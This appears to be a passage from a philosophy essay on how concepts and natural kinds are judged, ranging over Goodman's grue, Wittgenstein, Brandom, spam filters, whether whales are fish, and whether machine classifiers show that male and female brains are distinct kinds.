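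Somebody has to say which needs are real and what to do when they compete, which Misak calls the standards problem. Her answer draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who took a true belief to be one that would stand up to all evidence and argument. Anyone who aims at truth in this sense must take everyone's experience seriously, so ignoring some people's experience is a mistake in inquiry as well as a moral failing. This helps when the dispute is about facts, but it helps less with the definition of death, since a surgeon and a grieving family could agree on every fact about a patient and still want to draw the line in different places.

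A practice can also succeed at a bad aim. Suppose a lender trains a program to find people who will accept loans at ruinous interest rates. The program groups customers in a way nobody had thought of, and nearly everyone in one group accepts. Judged by the lender's aim, this grouping is an excellent concept. Thomasson acknowledges that concepts, like fences and poisons, can serve those in power without benefiting people in general.

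The pragmatist can criticise such a concept in two ways. One is to show that it fails at its professed aim. People introduced racial categories as if they were natural kinds that would explain and predict, but the categories failed at that and gave discrimination a scientific air. The other is to criticise the aim itself, which Isaac includes in the assessment of a concept. Sally Haslanger, for instance, wants to give the concepts of race and gender a new aim, to help people recognise and fight injustice. She defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom others subordinate because they take her body to be female. She accepts that a society without such subordination would have no women in this sense.

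But we can't work out which aims are good just by thinking of concepts as tools. Thomasson leaves that question aside and argues only that people who share an aim can have objective reasons to prefer one concept to another. This limit on the test seems right to me, so it makes sense to state the aim along with the verdict.

Stating the intended aim may not be enough, because other people can use a concept for something else. Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, argues that we should also consider what a concept enables people to do, whether or not anyone intended it. A hospital might create the category "high-risk patient" to decide who gets extra nurse visits, and an insurer might then use it to decide whose premiums to raise. The category could be equally accurate in both cases. When two concepts serve the intended aim about equally well, Marchiori suggests that such side effects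 give us a reason to prefer one.

### Luck and coherence

People can also achieve an aim by luck, or only for a while. William James seemed to think that a belief could be good because it satisfied the believer. Misak recounts that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey replied with the example of belief in hell. Whether that belief is useful depends on whether there is a hell, because if there isn't, the believer has given up a good deal of enjoyment for nothing. Ramsey, himself a pragmatist, concluded that concepts have to fit the facts to be useful for long.

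Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, proposes a stricter notion of success, which he calls operational coherence, in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). An activity is operationally coherent if its actions fit together in a way that suits its aim. For example, a cook acts coherently when he adds salt, tastes the soup and adds a little more. If he threw in salt with his eyes shut, he might produce the same soup, but his success would give him no reason to trust the method again.

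Chang's earlier history of thermometers, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes how the French physicist Victor Regnault tried in the 1840s to decide which kind of thermometer to trust at high temperatures. He couldn't compare their readings with the true temperature, because he needed a thermometer to find it. Instead he checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed there, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different pressures, so he preferred them. A chemist using a mercury thermometer might have got a usable result on a particular day, but could not have counted on a colleague getting the same result with a thermometer made from different glass.

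Coherence comes in degrees, and Chang is willing to credit discarded concepts with some of it. Thomasson gives "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released, as an example of a term with no hope of serving its function. Chang points out that chemists did a lot of orderly work with it. Joseph Priestley took the gas we call hydrogen to be phlogiston, or something very rich in it, and expected it to turn the ash-like residue of a metal back into the metal. He heated a compound of lead in the gas and got lead. On Chang's view, "phlogiston" was good for some things, and its later failures don't cancel that. (Critics reply that only some contact with real properties could explain why an activity keeps working.)

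### A record of prediction

Coherence still doesn't decide between "green" and "grue". Before 2030, a jeweller who sorts stones by "grue" can be just as consistent as anyone else. Goodman's solution was to look at which category people have actually used.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman said that people project a category when they extend what they have found in some of its members to others they haven't examined. A category that people have projected many times is entrenched. If two hypotheses fit all the evidence but disagree about a future case, then, other things being equal, we should reject the one with the less entrenched category. People have projected "green" for thousands of years, about leaves, unripe fruit and much else, but hardly anyone has projected "grue". So we should expect the emerald of 2031 to be green.

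Goodman allowed for new concepts. Entrenchment belongs to the category rather than the word, so past projections of "green" also count for the German word *grün*. A new category can also inherit some entrenchment from an older, higher-level one. When chemists discover an element, they have never projected its name, but they have projected the names of many other elements and can reasonably expect its samples to behave alike. Goodman described entrenchment as the result of "inertia modified by invention", and he didn't think the theory had to explain why some categories became entrenched and others didn't.

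Entrenchment only decides between hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out, so an old category doesn't automatically win over a better new one. "Fish" with whales included was once far more entrenched than *piscis*, and "Scorpio" has a very long history. But people can reject the claim that all Scorpios are secretive by meeting a few who aren't, however old the category is.

A more serious difficulty is that Goodman counted how often people had projected a category, not how often they had turned out to be right. Counting successes wouldn't help either, since every correct prediction people made about emeralds using "green" would also have been correct using "grue". The only difference is that people actually used "green". If our ancestors had used "grue" instead, the same rule would justify expecting blue emeralds in 2031.

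Goodman accepted this. He held that entrenchment is what makes a category right. People who think that "green" simply matches the world better will object that it became entrenched because it was right. Entrenchment is also an awkward test for a category that a program has just formed. If nobody has used the category or anything related to it, it has no record, however well it might work.

### Regular use and correct use

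Both tests so far assume that people are using a concept in some definite way. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) shows why this is harder to establish than it looks. In its example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

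So the pupil's past behaviour doesn't settle which rule he was following, or whether 1004 is a mistake. His dispositions don't settle it either. If the correct answer were whatever he is regularly disposed to write, 1004 would be correct for him, and nothing he was disposed to do could be wrong. But a person can use a word consistently and still use it wrongly, like someone who always says "refute" to mean "deny".

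Writing the rule down doesn't solve the problem, because the pupil can misapply that too. If he needs a second rule to tell him how to apply the first, he will need a third for the second. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we see this grasp in what people call following the rule or going against it in actual cases.

In a community, other people can treat a use as a mistake. A teacher, for example, says "no", shows the pupil what to do, and gets him to do it again. Someone who relies only on his own memory of how he meant to use a word has no such check. Wittgenstein compared a similar case to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports were true.

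A whole community can be wrong about how to apply a concept. If everyone in a village takes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, they have all made a mistake, and some of them may die from it. Defining correct use as whatever most of the community does would rule out such mistakes, and so would repeat the pupil's problem for the community as a whole.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom tries to avoid this by looking at how people give and ask for reasons. Suppose an electrician says that a pipe is copper. This commits her to other claims, such as that the pipe conducts electricity. Others can ask what entitles her to say it, and she might point to the colour. If a colleague scratches the pipe and finds plastic under the paint, the electrician loses her entitlement. Each person keeps track of what the others are committed to and entitled to. No one's verdict is final, including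 the majority's, because anyone can ask for the reasons behind it.

On this account, having a concept means knowing how to make these inferences. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to call the thing coloured, or as a reason not to call it green. It responds to red things without applying the concept of red, just as iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting without having the concept of damp.

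### Testing the inferences

Shared norms make it possible to use a concept correctly, but the concept can still be a bad one. If having a concept means accepting certain inferences, we can ask whether those inferences are good. The simplest example of how they can fail is "tonk", a word the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960.

Prior's word "tonk" has two rules. The first lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, for any statement B. The second lets us infer B from "A tonk B". Paris is in France, so by the first rule, Paris is in France tonk the moon is made of cheese. By the second, the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who accepts "tonk" can infer any statement from any other, which would make reasoning pointless. Prior wanted to show that we can't give a logical word a good meaning just by laying down any rules we like.

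Michael Dummett saw that ordinary words can have a similar fault. His example, in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), was "Boche", an old slur for Germans. People who used it applied it to anyone of German nationality and inferred that the person was barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans, a conclusion that nationality doesn't support.

Dummett required harmony between the grounds for applying a word and the consequences of applying it, so that people conclude no more from a statement than their grounds for making it support. "And" meets this requirement because someone needs both A and B to say "A and B", and only A and B follow from it. "Tonk" fails because someone who has only A can say "A tonk B" and then conclude B. Nuel Belnap had already proposed a formal check for logical words in 1962, in reply to Prior. Under his check, a new logical word shouldn't let anyone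 prove a statement that doesn't contain the word unless they could already prove it without the word.

That check would be too strict if applied to every concept. The concept of temperature lets people look at a thread of mercury in a glass tube and conclude that a candle in the same water would melt. Nobody could do that before there were thermometers, and allowing such new inferences is one of the best things about the concept. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom therefore amends the requirement so that a concept may introduce a new inference as long as people can defend it. On his view, the slur is bad because its inference is indefensible, whether or not anyone had drawn it before.

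| Expression | Grounds for using it | What its users conclude | Can they defend the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | A, and also B | A, and also B | Yes, and nothing is new |
| "A tonk B" | A | B | No |
| "Boche" | The person is German | The person is cruel | No |
| "80 °C" | The mercury stands at 80 | Candle wax in the water will melt | Yes, by experiment |
| "Scorpio" | A birthday in early November | The person is secretive | No |

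A single word can hide a bad inference, so Brandom recommends stating the inference explicitly. The word "Boche" carries the inference "If someone is German, he is cruel", which few people would calmly defend once it is spelled out. Someone who rejects the inference should give up the word, since even saying "he is not a Boche" leaves the inference in place for other people. Brandom recalls that when a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde answered that the word was not one of his.

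This leaves open what counts as a good defence. In 1915 plenty of people in Britain would have defended the slur with stories from the newspapers, and their neighbours would have accepted it. Brandom can reply that their neighbours' acceptance didn't by itself entitle them to use the slur, and that later critics could still challenge the stories. But then the quality of the defence depends on the evidence about Germans, not only on what the people in the practice agree to.

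The test also works on labels for learned categories. Take the supermarket customers whom the marketing department named "new parents". The grounds for applying the label are lots of nappies and very little wine in the basket. The consequences are that the customer has a baby at home and that it is a first baby, so the family may want a pram. Suppose the shop asks 200 people in the group, and 170 have a baby but only 60 have a first baby. Inferring a baby from the basket is then right 85% of the time, but inferring a first baby is right only 30% of the time. The shop could keep the group and drop the word "new". An accuracy of 85% might be high enough for sending out a nappy voucher but far too low for telling an employer which of its staff have just had a child.

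## Where do the two standards disagree, and can they be combined?

A concept can meet either standard, tracking a natural kind or being useful to someone, without meeting the other. For example, the supermarket's group of nappy buyers may be fine for sending out vouchers even if no scientist would call it a natural kind. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Serves people's aims | Serves no present aim |
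|---|---|---|
| Tracks a natural kind | Chemical element | Species of malaria mosquito, in 1850 |
| Tracks no natural kind | Weed | Hysteria |

The concept of an element does well by both standards. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements, and in 1871 he predicted that one of them would be a metal about six times as dense as water. Four years later the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium. He first measured it as only 4.7 times as dense as water. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer sample measured 5.9.

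Several species of *Anopheles* mosquito look almost identical, but some often give people malaria and others rarely do. In 1850 nobody knew that mosquitoes carried malaria, so telling these species apart had little practical use. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, remarks that nature has so many divisions that some could be real and matter to no one. He also reports that separating the *Anopheles* species later helped people understand how malaria spreads. A representationalist would say that the concept of each species would already have been good in 1850, while a pragmatist would say that it became good when people could use it to fight malaria.

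A weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it. A gardener who hears that a seedling is a weed knows to pull it up, but a botanist can't work out its family, leaf shape or lifespan from that alone. Many weeds do grow fast in freshly dug soil, because plants like that get into gardens most easily. But an oak seedling in a vegetable bed is as much a weed as a dandelion, and it stops being one if the gardener decides she wants an oak.

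"Hysteria" fails both tests. Doctors once believed that childlessness gave women a range of symptoms, including delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, notes that childlessness turned out not to cause this cluster of symptoms. The diagnosis was also bad for patients, because telling a woman who was short of breath from heart disease to have a baby could have killed her.

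"Phlogiston" is harder to judge because it explained some observations for a time. Chemists thought charcoal was rich in phlogiston and passed it to an ore when the two were heated together, which explained why this produces a metal. They also thought air could absorb only so much phlogiston, which explained why a candle goes out in a sealed jar. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is odd if they are losing phlogiston, and the red ash of mercury turns back into mercury without any charcoal. Antoine Lavoisier could explain all of this with oxygen.

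Phlogiston never existed, so a representationalist has to explain how the concept could still work. Philip Kitcher argues that some of the chemists' words referred to real things even though their theory was false. When Joseph Priestley described breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was talking about oxygen. Similarly, chemists were right to group burning with rusting, even though they wrongly believed that both release phlogiston.

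### Would success be a coincidence?

Realists hold that which kinds are natural doesn't depend on us. Their strongest argument is that a concept's success would be a coincidence unless the concept tracked something in the world. If the periodic table were only a convenient way to arrange chemicals, there would have been no reason for a metal nobody had seen to have the density Mendeleev predicted. Phlogiston seems to fit the argument too, because chemists did well with the concept where their groupings were right and badly where it mattered whether the substance existed.

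Pragmatists reply that we have no way of finding out which concepts track kinds except by seeing which ones succeed. Nobody can compare the periodic table with a list of nature's own kinds. Franklin-Hall develops this into a serious problem for realists. Scientists' categories depend partly on what they want to explain. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. She also cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that chemists who cared more about the speed of reactions might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight. (Heavy hydrogen has one proton, just like ordinary hydrogen, but it often reacts more slowly.)

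The realist thinks that natural kinds don't depend on our interests, but she learns what they are from categories that do. She then has to explain why we happened to have the right interests, so she seems to rely on a coincidence, as she accused the pragmatist of doing.

She might say that scientists with the wrong interests would fail and have to change them. Franklin-Hall answers that they wouldn't fail by their own standards. Someone who cared only about very coarse patterns would use very coarse categories, and could predict those patterns as accurately as we predict finer ones. They couldn't learn from their results that they were interested in the wrong things.

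This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know the one correct list of kinds, but it doesn't show that tracking is the same as success. Success may be our only evidence of tracking, but the two are still different, just as a burglar is different from the footprints he leaves. If a concept keeps producing predictions that could easily have failed, as Mendeleev's did, it's reasonable to think it tracks some regularity, even if people with other interests would have picked a different one.

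Some kinds of success don't support even this much. A gardener uses the concept "weed" successfully because she decides which plants count as weeds. We don't need a hidden similarity between dandelions and oak seedlings to explain why her vegetable bed is tidy.

### Money and spam

So far the realist could assume that the kinds existed before people began sorting things into them. That isn't true of money or crime. Sawyer, in *Kinds of Kinds*, points out that people can change what makes someone a criminal but can't change what makes an atom hydrogen. An atom is hydrogen if it has one proton, whatever laws people pass. But begging became a crime in the UK under the Vagrancy Act of 1824 and stopped being one in Scotland in 1982.

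Sawyer uses Khalidi's division of social kinds by how much they depend on people's attitudes. Someone is prime minister only if people treat that particular person as prime minister. Money doesn't require an attitude to each note. A new banknote that slips behind the printing press is still money, even though nobody has ever thought about it, because people accept other notes like it. A recession doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to recessions, so an economy could go through one before anybody had the concept.

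A concept of money can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, but its accuracy depends partly on whether it captures how people use money. Pointing out that a banknote is made of paper doesn't show that shopkeepers are wrong to treat it as money.

Spam is a useful example because machines have to recognise it. It is roughly email that people didn't ask for and don't want, usually sent in bulk. Whether a message is spam depends on who gets it, since a shoe shop's weekly offers may be welcome to one customer and spam to another. The text alone can't settle the question, which is one reason email companies train their filters on messages that users have marked as junk.

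Suppose that in January a filter learns to block messages containing "free pills". Out of 1,000 messages, 400 are spam and 600 are mail that people want. The phrase appears in 360 of the spam messages and 6 of the wanted ones, so the filter catches 90% of the spam, and over 98% of what it blocks is spam. Then sales drop, so the senders start writing "fr3e p1lls". By June only 40 of every 400 spam messages contain the original phrase, while the wanted mail hasn't changed. The filter now catches 10% of the spam, and 13% of what it blocks is wanted mail.

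The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process in people, which he called a looping effect. People may change when they learn how psychiatrists have classified them, and the psychiatrists then have to revise the classification. In his best-known case, multiple personality, patients learned what doctors expected as the diagnosis spread in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and they began to report more and more personalities. Spammers differ from these patients because they try to escape their category rather than fit it. The email itself also can't react to being blocked, so any reaction comes from its sender.

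The economics of spam give a filter something stable to track. Sending a million messages costs almost nothing, so a sender can make money even if only ten people buy. Whatever the messages say, the sender has to reach huge numbers of strangers and usually has to hide where the messages come from. A filter that detects these signs will probably keep working longer than one that relies on "free pills". It will still miss some spam, because a customer who gets tired of the shoe shop's offers will start to consider them spam even though the shop hasn't changed what it does.

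### Views that use both standards

Several philosophers think that whether a kind is natural depends partly on the world and partly on our aims. Richard Boyd, who required a mechanism behind each property cluster, was one of them. According to his accommodation thesis, as Brigandt describes it, each discipline has its own concepts, ways of drawing inferences, and things to predict and explain. Its kinds are natural to the extent that those inferences fit the relevant causes in the world. "Hysteria" fails this test because the causes doctors believed in didn't exist. A rule that treats "free pills" as a sign of spam does well on this test in January and badly in June, even though the aim is still to block spam.

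Brigandt thinks a whole discipline is too large a unit. Aims can differ within one science, as with the two ways of counting genes, and a concept that is good for predicting something may be useless for explaining it.

Kitcher applied a similar idea to species in the 1980s. He argued that there is no single correct way to divide organisms into species, because biologists ask different questions. Some whiptail lizards, for example, are all female and reproduce without mating. A biologist who defines a species as a group that interbreeds can't classify them as a species, but one who defines it by descent can. A division is still acceptable only if it helps answer some biological question, and the facts about the organisms determine whether it does.

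Kitcher later gave practical aims a role as well. Franklin-Hall reports that on one version of his view, the natural kinds are the categories that best serve the purposes a community would endorse after a well-informed democratic discussion. She imagines that our way of classifying particles makes it easy for anyone to build terrible weapons. A theory that counts practical aims might then have to say that a safer classification gives the real natural kinds of physics. The danger would be a good reason to keep the physics secret, but it's hard to see how it could be a reason to think there are different kinds of particle.

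Franklin-Hall also points out that if our only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, a theory based solely on our aims would make those four things a natural kind. She therefore counts only aims that have to do with knowledge. But these could also have been different. For example, animals of different species that live in the same place can have more similar tooth wear than animals of one species that live far apart, so someone who studied only tooth wear wouldn't need to sort animals by species.

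Her solution is to say that a category is a natural kind if it would serve not only us but also most inquirers whose aims and abilities are somewhat different from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks, because many different purposes lead to the same one. They exist partly because properties cluster, so that people interested in different properties of an animal often end up with the same groups. They also exist because some things do similar work in many places. Neurons, for instance, help explain what goes on in snails and in seals, and biologists with very different questions about animals would all need the concept. (A similar thought lies behind comparisons of independently trained models.)

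Brigandt objects that a concept can be excellent for one important aim and useless for every other, and he worries that Franklin-Hall's account leaves out most social kinds. She asks only that a kind serve most inquirers who are fairly close to us, though Brigandt says she requires it to serve every possible aim, and doubts that any kind could. The harder question is how close those inquirers have to be. Perhaps even species won't qualify if we include very distant inquirers, but if we include only near ones, we are almost back to our own aims. Franklin-Hall accepts that where we stop depends on us. "Spam" would presumably be what she calls a neutral kind, one that serves actual inquirers but not enough of the others.

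Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon's grounded functionality account is more permissive. As Ludwig (2023) explains in *From naturalness to materiality*, it requires that a kind serve the aims of some program of classification, which need not concern knowledge, and that it do so because of how the world is. A spam category that works because of how bulk senders operate seems to meet both conditions. "Weed" meets the first, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, since what counts as a weed depends mostly on what the gardener wants.

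Ereshefsky and Reydon also discuss people who count whales as fish because the animals share a habitat and live in similar ways. They say this grouping isn't a natural kind unless the community has a well-confirmed account of how its aims connect with the facts. Ludwig thinks this requirement is too strict for many ethnobiologists, who study how communities classify plants and animals. They want to know whether a local category picks out a real cluster and helps people make a living, and it can do both without anyone having a theory about it. Other ethnobiologists reserve "natural kind" for categories that unconnected cultures all recognise, and for them the requirement isn't strict enough.

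Ludwig has no objection to grounded functionality as an account of one interesting set of categories, but he doesn't think that it, or anything else, is a general theory of natural kinds. He would rather ask how much the material world limits the ways people can draw a category, which is a matter of degree. This seems like the more useful question for the spam filter, because knowing which tricks would get past the filter helps an engineer much more than knowing whether spam is a natural kind.

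Brigandt also wants philosophers to give up the term "natural kind", because he thinks it hides the role of human aims. He argues that practical, ethical and political aims can legitimately affect where scientists draw a boundary. One of his examples is the Alabama sturgeon, a fish that biologists could treat either as a separate species or as one population of a larger species that isn't in danger. Treating it as a separate species allowed it to be listed as critically endangered. But splitting species doesn't always help conservation, because if biologists split off every population, there would be too many tiny species to protect.

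Khalidi disagrees because he thinks such aims can distract investigators from the real causal patterns. That is a danger, but the sturgeon doesn't seem to be a case of it. Biologists have several definitions of a species, and wanting to save the fish can be a reason to choose one over another, but not to report a genetic difference that isn't there. Khalidi's complaint would be justified if someone let that wish affect the measurements too.

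### Are whales fish?

Two bloggers had much the same argument online. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, made the pragmatist's case in Slate Star Codex's *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale isn't a *dag*, the Hebrew word for a fish. Solomon wants to know which ministry should be in charge of whale oil, the coastal one with ships or the inland one whose hunters ride horses, and he doesn't care about genes or the whale's tiny hairs.

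Alexander concludes that whales have hairs as a matter of fact, but that whether they are fish is negotiable. He compares categories to national borders, which can be stupid but not false. A category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, because nobody could have a use for it. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* argues instead that public opinion decides, and that whales are no longer fish because almost all educated people are now confident that they aren't.

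In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Zack M. Davis (2021) argues against classifying dolphins as fish. He admits that dolphins resemble fish in obvious ways and that the old category may have been good enough for sailors. But people have since learned much more about dolphins, and someone who wants to predict what they are like has to consider everything they share with horses and monkeys.

The disagreement is easier to see if we list what a person would expect of a whale after hearing only its category.

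| Question about a whale | Expected of a *dag* | Expected of a mammal | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do hunters need a boat? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it breathe air? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it feed its young on milk? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it warm-blooded? | No | Yes | Yes |

"Mammal" gives the right answer three times and *dag* once, and adding questions about bones or genes would widen the gap. That supports Davis, but Solomon asked only the question in the top row. As a reader commented under Davis's post, other people will sometimes care about different regularities.

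People's aims decide which rows matter, but they can't change the last column. Alexander is right that a boundary can't be false by itself, but it can still lead people to false conclusions, as Goodman pointed out. If Solomon concluded that a whale never needs to come up for air because it is a *dag*, he would be wrong whatever his ministries were for. A defender of Alexander in *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others* says that he never claimed the choice of categories was wholly arbitrary, and Alexander added a clarifying note to his post in December 2019.

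The whale example was partly a stand-in for gender. Alexander argued that classing people as men or women by how they identify, rather than by their chromosomes, redraws a boundary and so can't be an error, and that it is worth doing if it saves lives. Davis explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that he wrote one of his replies without naming Alexander to address the philosophy without the politics.

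Brigandt suggests that a single definition of gender may not be able to serve every legitimate aim. We may need one definition to explain why women and men are treated unequally and another to recognise the identities of trans people. A clinic could need one category to decide whom to invite for cervical screening and another to decide how to address the people who come. Both categories can be sound, but the clinic will make mistakes if it uses one word for both and assumes that everyone it addresses as a woman has a cervix, or that nobody else does.

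## Does accurate classification show that a category is real?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether human brains come in two types, male and female, and about what it means that a computer can often tell a man's brain from a woman's. Both sides accept that men's and women's brains differ on average; men's are larger, for example. The question is whether "male brain" names a kind of brain or just means a brain that belongs to a man.

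### Mosaics

*Sex beyond the genitalia* (Joel, Berman and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for there to be two types of brain. First, the features that differ by sex, such as the volume of a region, should hardly overlap between males and females. Second, each brain should have all of these features in the male form or all in the female form.

They tested the conditions on scans of more than 1,400 brains from four datasets. In the first dataset, they measured grey matter in 116 brain regions of 169 women and 112 men, and kept the ten regions where the sexes differed most. Even in those regions, the averages for men and women were only 0.70 to 0.84 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely people vary around their average), so the scores of men and women overlapped a lot. For each region, they labelled a score "male-end" if it fell in the range of the most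 extreme third of the men, "female-end" if it fell in the range of the most extreme third of the women, and "intermediate" otherwise.

Only 6% of the brains had all ten regions in one zone, while 35% had at least one region at each end. The remaining 59% had intermediate regions and regions from only one end. Across all the brain measures, the share with features from both ends ranged from 23% to 53%, and the share of consistent brains from 0.7% to 10.5%. So the main finding, that most brains are mosaics, is true only if intermediate features count as part of a mosaic.

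The consistency condition is also very demanding. For comparison, Joel and colleagues examined ten highly stereotyped activities, such as playing video games and watching talk shows, among 263 psychology students. They accept that these activities sort the students into two meaningful groups by sex. Yet 55% of the students had features from both ends, and only 1.2% were consistent.

### Predicting sex from a scan

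Critics replied that a computer could still sort the brains by sex. The sociologist Jeffrey Lockhart recounts in *Because the machine can discriminate* (2023) that a team led by Marco Del Giudice posted a rebuttal eight days after the mosaic paper appeared. The team had used Joel's own data to predict people's sex, with accuracies between 68.5% and 77.2%. Jonathan Rosenblatt reached about 80% and concluded that brains are typically male or typically female.

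Chekroud, Ward and colleagues did better in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females* (2016). They trained a classifier on brain scans of 1,166 people aged 19 to 35 and tested it on 400 others. It predicted sex from a weighted combination of many measurements, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer, and classified about 93% of the 400 correctly. Women made up 58% of the whole sample, so always guessing "female" would have been right a little more than half the time. Chekroud and colleagues agreed with Joel that there is no strict dichotomy. But they argued that there could still be two classes, just as cats and dogs are two classes even though no single physical feature reliably separates them.

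In *Deep learning models reveal replicable, generalizable, and behaviorally relevant sex differences*, Ryali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable units, to classify people's sex from scans that record brain activity over time. The scans came from about 1,500 adults aged 20 to 35 in three cohorts. The network was more than 90% accurate in cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of a sample and test it on the rest, holding out a different part each time. The sexes differed by more than 1.5 standard deviations on the brain features that mattered most to the network's predictions. The team took its results to refute the "continuum hypothesis", according to Beautiful Minds' *Researchers are able to classify male and female brains with >90% accuracy*.

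In a letter to the journal, Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (*Not so binary or generalizable*, 2025) replied that the network got the sex of 18% of people wrong when Ryali's team tested it out of sample. Its 82% accuracy equals the average of the best results in the 53 papers that Lockhart had reviewed earlier. Ryali's team did find the sex differences in repeated scans of the same people and in separate cohorts, but a difference can replicate even when accuracy falls.

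The letter also criticizes the team for not examining brain size, which affects how regions connect. This is a serious concern for such classifiers. When Chekroud and colleagues removed the statistical effect of head size, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. But that correction may go too far, because sex and head size are closely related, so removing the effect of head size can also remove real effects of sex.

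### A hundred small differences

Suppose the classifiers are as good as their makers claim. A simple calculation shows why there still might not be two kinds of brain.

Suppose scientists measure 100 features in equal numbers of men and women. The average man and the average woman differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each feature, and the scientists score every feature so that the male average is higher. Within each sex the scores follow a bell curve and are independent, so a man who scores high on one feature is no more likely than other men to score high on another.

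The best way to guess someone's sex from one feature is to split the scores halfway between the two averages. This puts the dividing line 0.15 standard deviations from each average. The share of people on the correct side is Φ(0.15), or 56%, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its average.

Suppose the scientists add up each person's 100 scores. The average man's total is 100 × 0.3 = 30 higher than the average woman's. The spread of the totals grows more slowly than this gap, because each person's high and low scores partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10. The averages are therefore 3 standard deviations apart, and the dividing line is 1.5 from each, so it classifies Φ(1.5) = 93% of people correctly.

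In general,

accuracy = Φ(D/2), where D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Here d₁ is the gap between the sexes on the first feature, d₂ the gap on the second, and so on. If the gaps are unequal, the best total gives more weight to the features with larger gaps. In the table, every gap is 0.3 and the number of features varies. The last column shows how accurately a person's sex predicts whether they fall above or below the dividing line on any one feature.

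| Features | D | Guessing sex from all the features | Guessing one feature from sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% | 56% |
| 37 | 1.82 | 82% | 56% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 93% | 56% |
| 400 | 6.00 | 99.9% | 56% |

Adding more features makes it easier to guess someone's sex, but knowing their sex still predicts each feature no better than before. It takes 37 such features to reach the 82% accuracy in the letter and 73 to reach 90%. Whether Ryali's network is right 82% or 90% of the time therefore has little bearing on whether there are two types of brain.

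Category utility supports the same point. In its guessing game, a player gets 50 of a person's 100 features right on average without knowing the person's sex, and 50.7 after learning it. (The second score would be 56 if the game let the player pick the likelier answer every time.) By contrast, learning whether an animal was a bird or a mammal took the player from half right to all right.

People of the same sex also aren't much more alike in this example. If we pick two men and a woman at random, the first man will be more like the woman overall than like the other man about 40% of the time. Joel's group reached a similar conclusion about real brains in *Analysis of Human Brain Structure* (2018). They could predict sex with about 80% accuracy, but knowing two people's sexes helped very little in predicting how similar their brains were.

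The average man in the example has 56 features on the male side and 44 on the female side. He is a mosaic, but a computer can still classify him as a man, so Joel and her critics can both be right about the data. A graph of everyone's totals would have two humps, although a graph of any single feature would have only one. This is a reason for caution about a plot that Lockhart and colleagues criticise, in which Ryali's men and women form two completely separate groups. The plot used measures that the network had derived while being trained to distinguish the sexes.

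A classifier would also be 93% accurate if men and women differed by 3 standard deviations on every feature and all 100 features rose and fell together within each sex. Any one feature would then carry all the information in the other 99, so the accuracy would again be Φ(1.5). But knowing a person's sex would now let us guess any feature with 93% accuracy. The features form a strong cluster only in this second case, although the classifier's score is the same in both.

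Real brain features are partly correlated, so it takes data to find out whether they are closer to fully independent or perfectly correlated. Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, studied 978 adults who did seven tasks in a scanner. The activity of a group of regions during a task typically differed between the sexes by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the example. Their classifier predicted sex with 88% accuracy from the whole pattern of activity across tasks. Other classifiers reached 86% from brain volumes and 91% from behaviour, though the last figure fell to 76% without grip strength.

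They then used each classifier to score how typical each person was of their sex. If there were two types of brain, we would expect a man with very male-typical brain activity to also have a male-typical brain structure. But the scores for activity, structure and behaviour were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.07 in size. Liu and colleagues built 16 classifiers, and fewer than 7% of the women and 2% of the men were classified correctly by all of them.

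The accuracies may be somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues selected the features that differed by sex using the same people they tested. They could check this only for brain structure, where selecting the features from a different dataset made almost no difference. Inflated accuracy also wouldn't explain why the typicality scores are unrelated.

### Ward's argument

In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) says neuroscientists disagree mainly about what it would take for there to be two types of brain, and much less about the experimental results. She argues that both sides make implausible assumptions about kinds.

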